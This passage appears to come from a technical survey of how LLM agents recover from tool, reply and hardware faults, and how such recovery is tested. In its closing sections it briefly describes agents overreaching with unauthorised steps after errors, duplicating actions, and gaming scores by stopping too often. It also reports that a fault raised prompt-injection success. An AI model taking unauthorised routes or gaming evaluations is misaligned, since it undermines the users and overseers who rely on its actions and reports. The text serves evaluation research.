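Overall, restarting used 22% less energy per success than resuming after early failures, while resuming used 24% less than restarting after late ones. A simple model explains the reversal. Let S be the energy used before the failure and E the energy of a fresh run. A restart uses S + E in total. A resumed run should need only E − S more, but in practice it uses some extra energy, Δ, which brings its total to E + Δ. If restarting succeeds with probability q₁ and resuming with probability q₂, restarting costs less per success when

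(S + E)/q₁ < (E + Δ)/q₂

After an early failure, S is small and a restart wastes little work. Restarted runs also succeeded more often (112 of 120, compared with 91 of 120 resumed runs). After a late failure, S was roughly three to four times as large, so the higher success rate did not justify repeating the whole task.

Rolling back was the safest single choice for Qwen3 30B. On average, it used 6.5% more energy per success than the most efficient method for each failure, compared with 15.2% for resuming and 18.7% for restarting. A rule for choosing a method at each failure selected rollback in 98 of 111 cases. Some of the differences in the table are too small to be reliable, including rollback's lead over restarting after early tool failures. With Mistral Small 3.2 and gpt-oss-20b, resuming used the least energy per success of the methods tested after late tool failures.

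These results apply to temporary faults and to tools that the harness can restore. A small separate test used wrong actions that the tools accepted without an error. When such a mistake came early, 3 of 13 resumed runs succeeded, compared with 12 of 13 restarted runs. The two groups contained different tasks because the comparison left out runs in which the agent corrected itself. Still, a gap this large suggests that resuming is a poor choice when the context contains an undetected mistake.

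### Training agents to recover

A recovery policy can also be part of the model's own behaviour. ReflectPO, a method by Li and Cai, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to notice and correct errors without outside help:

1. The model attempts each task eight times, and the system saves the environment's state along the way.
2. The system looks for two signs of trouble. One is a point where attempts with the same history split and led to different results. The other is a repeated sequence of actions and observations.
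3. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes a hint about what to check or change.
4. The system restores the state after the suspect actions, adds the hint and lets the agent continue. The earlier actions remain in the context, so the agent has to recover from them instead of avoiding them.
5. Before updating the model, the system removes the hint. The model therefore learns to take the recovery actions without one.

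The training signal for a recovery attempt, known as its advantage, is

A = clip((R_new − R_old)/σ, −1, 1)

where R_new is the final reward after the hint, R_old is the reward of the original attempt, σ is a measure of how much rewards vary across the batch, and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the hint led to a better result, training makes the new actions more likely. If it led to a worse one, training makes them less likely. For the original attempts, ReflectPO compares the average reward after each choice with the average over all attempts that reached the same point.

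Li and Cai tested the method on BFCL multi-turn and τ²-bench. Reinforce++ is a standard reinforcement learning method without the recovery attempts.

| Model | Before training | Reinforce++ | ReflectPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.2% | 35.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.6% | 41.3% | 45.4% |

Better recovery explains only part of the improvement. For Qwen3-8B, comparing the original attempts in more detail raised the overall score 1.9 points above Reinforce++, even without recovery attempts. Adding recovery attempts raised it another 2.1 points. Nearly all of this second gain came from hints based on different results, and adding hints based on loops raised the score by only 0.1 points.

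ReflectPO also reduced the number of errors, but its effect on recovery was small. The share of wrong steps that Qwen3-8B later corrected was 2.5 percentage points higher with ReflectPO than with Reinforce++, and the share of runs with errors in which it corrected all of them was 2.7 points higher. Reinforce++ had barely changed the original rates, so the model trained with ReflectPO still left about four in five wrong steps uncorrected.

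## Testing recovery policies

Developers test recovery policies because a policy that looks sensible can still fail in use. One main method is to freeze a state in which an agent has already failed and try several responses from it. The other is to start with a working run and break something on purpose, for example by making a tool return an error.

### Starting from a failed state

*Recovery-Bench* tests models on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench that another model has already failed. According to Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempts the tasks first. The benchmark keeps only the failed runs, and a second model takes over with what the first one left behind.

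The five models in the 2025 test averaged 26.3% on ordinary Terminal-Bench and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place to third, and GPT-5 came first on Recovery-Bench after scoring 20.2% on the ordinary tasks. Part of the drop in the average may come from the choice of tasks, because Recovery-Bench excludes any that GPT-4o mini could solve.

Letta also varied what the second model received. Models did best when given only the altered files, worse when also given a summary of the earlier actions, and worst when given the full record. In AgentRewind, by contrast, a note about the failed attempt helped a great deal. But there the same agent wrote the note, and the system restored the files.

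To compare policies instead of models, a tester keeps the failed state fixed and varies the response:

1. Save the agent's context and environment at the failure.
2. Fix the candidate responses, such as retrying, verifying or replacing the agent.
3. Run each response several times, restoring the saved state before every run.
4. Choose the response with the most successes on one half of the runs, keeping any ties.
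5. Score that choice on the other half.

The split matters because the response that scores best in a small test often does so by luck. Suppose three responses each succeed half the time and each runs four times. On average, the best of the three will succeed in about 71% of its test runs, but it will still succeed only 50% of the time on new runs.

### Agreement without success

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, ran this kind of test on 12 failed states from Recovery-Bench. The responses were to retry, verify or replace the agent. Three GPT-5.6 models ran each response eight times from each state, for a total of 864 episodes. The first four repeats were for choosing a response and the last four for scoring it.

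They also measured agreement, the share of comparisons in which runs from the two halves produce the same winner or the same tie. Evaluators often treat agreement as a sign that a result is stable. The table shows the results when each comparison used one run per response from each half.

| Model | Agreement | Comparisons in which every run failed | Success of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
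| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.4% | 85.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.6% | 77.6% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.4% | 70.8% | 8.3% |

For Luna, the two halves agreed 85.4% of the time, but only because every response had failed in both. When all three responses fail, they tie, and a three-way tie in both halves counts as agreement. With four runs per response, Luna's success rate stayed at 1.4%, but its agreement fell to 66.7% because even one success can break a tie.

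The success rates measure recovery less directly than they appear to, because they also reflect failures to follow the test's protocol. The model failed to follow it in 487 of the 864 episodes, and only one of these earned any reward. Another 13 episodes were invalid attempts. The benchmark's own checker examined the work in the remaining 364 and gave a reward in 46, or 12.6%. Leaving out the protocol failures would overstate the models' performance, since an agent that cannot follow its harness's protocol is no use in practice. But a developer needs to count them separately, because a clearer protocol might fix them without any change to the recovery policy.

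Picking the model by its agreement also worked poorly, with 1.3% success on the held-out runs, compared with 6.5% when picking the model and response by average success. Having Sol verify every time achieved 14.6%. With only 12 states, the uncertainty ranges for these three figures overlap.

A second test used planning problems, which the models could often solve. For Terra in one set of 24 saved states, agreement fell from 40.4% with one run per response to 8.3% with four, while success stayed at about 76%, compared with 77.1% for always verifying. In all six combinations of model and problem set, choosing a response from one run of each did slightly worse than always verifying. A policy that chooses a response separately for each state therefore needs far more evidence than this to be worthwhile.

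### Why the same winners can hide different success rates

Even unlimited runs would not solve the problem if the tester recorded only the winners. Suppose that two responses cost the same and succeed independently with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. In each round, let Y₁ and Y₂ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Now define two other responses by swapping the pair and reversing each outcome:

Z₁ = 1 − Y₂ and Z₂ = 1 − Y₁

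Z₁ succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and Z₂ with probability 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. But in every round,

Z₁ − Z₂ = (1 − Y₂) − (1 − Y₁) = Y₁ − Y₂

The first response's lead over the second and the record of wins and ties are therefore the same in both cases after any number of rounds. Someone who sees only that record cannot tell whether the better response succeeds 90% or 20% of the time.

With enough rounds, the record of winners shows the difference between the two responses' success rates, d, but not their average, m. The two rates are m + d/2 and m − d/2. In the example, d is 0.1 in both cases, while m is 0.85 in one and 0.15 in the other.

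Xu, Yang and colleagues recommend reporting four quantities, all of which a tester can calculate from runs already collected:

- **Agreement:** how often separate sets of runs choose the same best response or responses.
- **All-zero fraction:** how often every response fails in both sets.
- **Held-out success:** how often the chosen response succeeds on runs that played no part in choosing it.
- **Pooled success:** the success rate of all the responses together.

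The tester also has to record which saved state each run started from. In an archive of Qwen3-8B runs, shuffling the links between runs and saved states typically changed the conclusion in 4 to 6 of 48 cases, even though every outcome stayed the same.

### How many runs a winner needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. Xu, Yang and colleagues use it to decide when a response has really won. With A responses, n runs of each and an accepted error probability of δ, the leader's observed success rate must exceed the runner-up's by more than

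2√(ln(2A/δ) / 2n)

Solving for n gives

n > 2 ln(2A/δ) / lead²

With three responses and a 5% error probability, ln(2A/δ) is ln 120, or about 4.79, so the number of runs per response must exceed about 9.57 divided by the square of the lead.

| Observed lead | Runs per response | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | about 60 | about 180 |
| 0.20 | about 240 | about 720 |
| 0.10 | about 960 | about 2,900 |
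| 0.05 | about 3,830 | about 11,500 |

Establishing a winner with half the lead takes four times as many runs. With eight runs per response, the required lead would be 1.09, but success rates cannot differ by more than 1. By this rule, the 864-episode study could not have established a winner for any single model and state, even if one response had always succeeded and the others had always failed.

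The observed lead also varies by chance, so a tester who expects a lead of 0.40 should plan for more than 60 runs. In simulations with a true lead of 0.40, the rule identified the winner 40.5% of the time with 64 runs per response and 97.9% of the time with 128. With a true lead of 0.06, it succeeded less than 0.1% of the time even with 512.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds whatever the true success rates are. A conventional test of only two responses would need about 390 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%. That is less than half of 960 but far more than eight.

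These numbers apply to each saved state separately. A developer who wants one policy for all tasks can instead run each response once on many different failed states to find which works best on average. Testing 960 different states is much more useful for this than repeating one state 960 times, which gives no information about other tasks.

### Breaking a working run

Every run in a frozen-state test starts after a failure, so the test cannot measure how often a recovery policy spoils a run that would have succeeded. A developer needs to know this rate to set the threshold for intervening. Fault injection can measure it if the tester also runs the policy on tasks without an injected fault.

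*ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice of deliberately causing faults in live systems to Netflix. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that faults are injected because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Agent benchmarks inject faults at different points.

**Faults in tools.** *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. A fault may be explicit, such as an error message, or implicit, such as a negative stock count in an otherwise normal-looking response, and either kind may be temporary or permanent. The benchmark fixes the faulty response in advance, so every model gets the same one.

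ToolMaze scores task success, recovery and how much extra work recovery takes. An agent counts as recovering if it retries after a temporary fault, finds another way to complete the task, or stops when there is none. The table gives average recovery rates for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
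| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Implicit | 28% | 18% |

With temporary implicit faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks without the warning and 43.25% with it. Developers should therefore test a policy with the prompt the agent will have in deployment, because a test that warns the agent may overestimate how well it will cope without a warning.

Recovery cost measures wasted tool calls. For a successful run it is 1 − c\*/c, where c is the number of calls the agent made from the fault onwards and c\* is the smallest number that would have been enough. A failed run scores 1. But the average counts runs that never reached the fault as zero, so an agent that gives up early can appear to recover with few wasted calls.

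*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar weakness with misleading data. Five agent setups, built on Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, passed an average of 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but 48% of tests in which the tool returned poor data.

**Faults in the model's replies.** AgentChaos intercepts the model's reply before it reaches the harness. It has 65 fault settings, including server errors, timeouts, empty replies and replies cut to 30% of their length. A fault may occur once, on every call, at random or in a burst. The score is the drop in the share of tasks the system solves on its first attempt.

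Truncated replies did the most harm. Systems usually detected a crash and tried again, but treated a truncated reply as a normal one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the coding system MapCoder lost an average of 48.6 percentage points on a set of programming problems, and three other systems lost 18 to 24 points.

The project page's figures show that the ranking of systems by robustness changes with the model. The page nevertheless concludes that the ranking is identical for all four models tested and that a system's design determines its robustness. MAD, a system in which several agents debate the answer, lost more performance than two of the other systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the least of all with GPT-5.2. MapCoder came last with every model, so design clearly matters, but the evidence does not show that the model is unimportant.

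*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) uses records of correct runs with 14 types of error inserted, along with real runs that already contained errors. Each model received a partly completed plan and had to explain what had gone wrong and write a new plan. This is closer to a frozen-state test than to a test that introduces a fault during a live run.

A language model scored most of the answers on plan structure, diagnosis and replanning. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, 69.2 out of 100, on errors from the latest round of tool calls. It scored 78.9 for diagnosis but 55.2 for replanning, which fits the finding in *SecondChance* that agents often cannot fix an error even when they know about it. Every model completed about 89% or more of the tasks, so completion rates alone would have shown little difference between them.

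**Hardware faults.** Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight. The error correction in modern graphics processors can repair one flipped bit but not two. The researchers compared more than 4,300 faulty runs with more than 2,400 clean ones, and measured task success, cost, and security and alignment behaviour.

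In runs with a malformed tool call, agents still completed the task 3.3% of the time with Granite4.1-30B and 25.9% with Qwen3.8-27B. They never recovered when the model repeated one token until it reached its output limit. The benchmark ended those runs because they contained no valid action, so the agents had no chance to try again.

Success rates also don't capture all the effects of faults and recovery. On smart-home tasks, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but its average output length rose by 51.3%. A test of task completion alone would also not have detected that one fault made the same model easier to attack. The fault raised the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 31% to 43%, while the share of ordinary tasks the model completed rose slightly, from 56% to 58%.

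These averages don't predict how often an agent will fail in use, because the testers chose how often each fault occurs. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) comes closer to real conditions. Its tool, MCP-Injector, bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. *ContinuityBench* combines the two designs by interrupting a working run, resuming it from the live state and varying how much the agent learns about the earlier work.

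### What should count as a pass

Task completion is too weak a test of recovery, because an agent can complete a task by paying twice or by using a password it should not have touched. It is also too strict when no permitted route remains and the agent is right to stop. A better rule would be:

pass = (task completed or justified stop) and no duplicated effect and no unauthorised step

A test that only compares the final state with the expected one can miss duplicated effects. If an agent sets a support ticket to "urgent" twice, the ticket looks the same as if the agent had set it once, but the second request may have sent another alert. To catch this, the test needs a separate record of every action the outside service carried out.

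In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Song Xu (2026) kept such a record while injecting ten kinds of fault into a harness. In the 200 cases where a crash or repeated request definitely occurred, three simpler harnesses each duplicated 117 actions. The full version, which used idempotency keys and checked with the service after a crash, duplicated none.

Without that check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 known cases where the harness crashed just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. A test should record uncertainty separately from duplication, because an agent that never duplicates a payment but cannot determine whether it paid has not fully recovered.

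The harnesses replayed 96 saved model responses, so the test measures the software rather than a model's decisions. It ran more than 7,500 trials on each of two operating systems, but these came from only 24 cases. Li's tests of missing replies and delayed requests do let the model choose what to do, and they measure how often it duplicates an action.

**No step outside authorisation.** Song Xu also injected invalid permissions. A harness that didn't check permissions carried out all 100 unauthorised actions, while those that checked before acting carried out none. The harness that added only this check worked about as fast as the one without it. The test shows that the check worked, but not whether an agent would look for a way around it.

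AuthorizationBench measures agents' own overreach, but its published summary does not separately report what they do after an error. An error can give an agent a reason to overreach, as in the PocketOS case, so a good test would deny the agent access, leave an unauthorised route open, and record whether the agent takes it.

**Credit for a justified stop.** An agent that stops should pass if it has established that no permitted route remains, has put right any half-finished work it safely could, and has told the user what happened. ToolMaze credits stopping when a task has become impossible, and Woo and colleagues credit it when a service refuses access. They also describe another benchmark, Bench2Robust, in which some tasks require the agent to recognise that no route remains.

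The test also needs similar tasks that the agent can still complete, as in AgentAbstain's pairs. Otherwise, an agent could score well by stopping after every fault.

The table shows which of the three criteria the tests in this section score.

| Test | Duplicated effects | Unauthorised steps | Justified stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Recovery-Bench* | No | No | No |
| AgentChaos | No | No | No |
| Guan and colleagues | No | No | No |
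| Rubey and colleagues | No | Only in separate security tests | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Woo and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Song Xu | Yes | Yes | No |

None of them scores all three, and the only one that scores both duplicates and unauthorised steps does not let the model choose its response. ToolMaze's recovery cost penalises extra calls, but it penalises a second flight booking no more than a second weather lookup.

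The choice of criteria can change which policy scores higher. Suppose two policies each handle the same 100 faults, 10 of which make the task impossible. The first policy completes 80 tasks but duplicates a payment in 12 of them, and it never correctly stops on an impossible task. The second completes 72 without a duplicate or an unauthorised step, and correctly stops in 8 of the impossible cases. The first scores higher on completions alone, by 80 to 72. If correct stops also count, and completions with a duplicate or an unauthorised step do not, the second scores higher by 80 to 68.

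A developer should report completed tasks, justified stops, unnecessary stops, duplicates and unauthorised steps separately, alongside any score from the fuller rule, because a policy that stops too often needs a different fix from one that makes the same payment twice. A single score can also mislead. In DelegationBench, a crude keyword rule beat most of the models on one score while ignoring much of what mattered.
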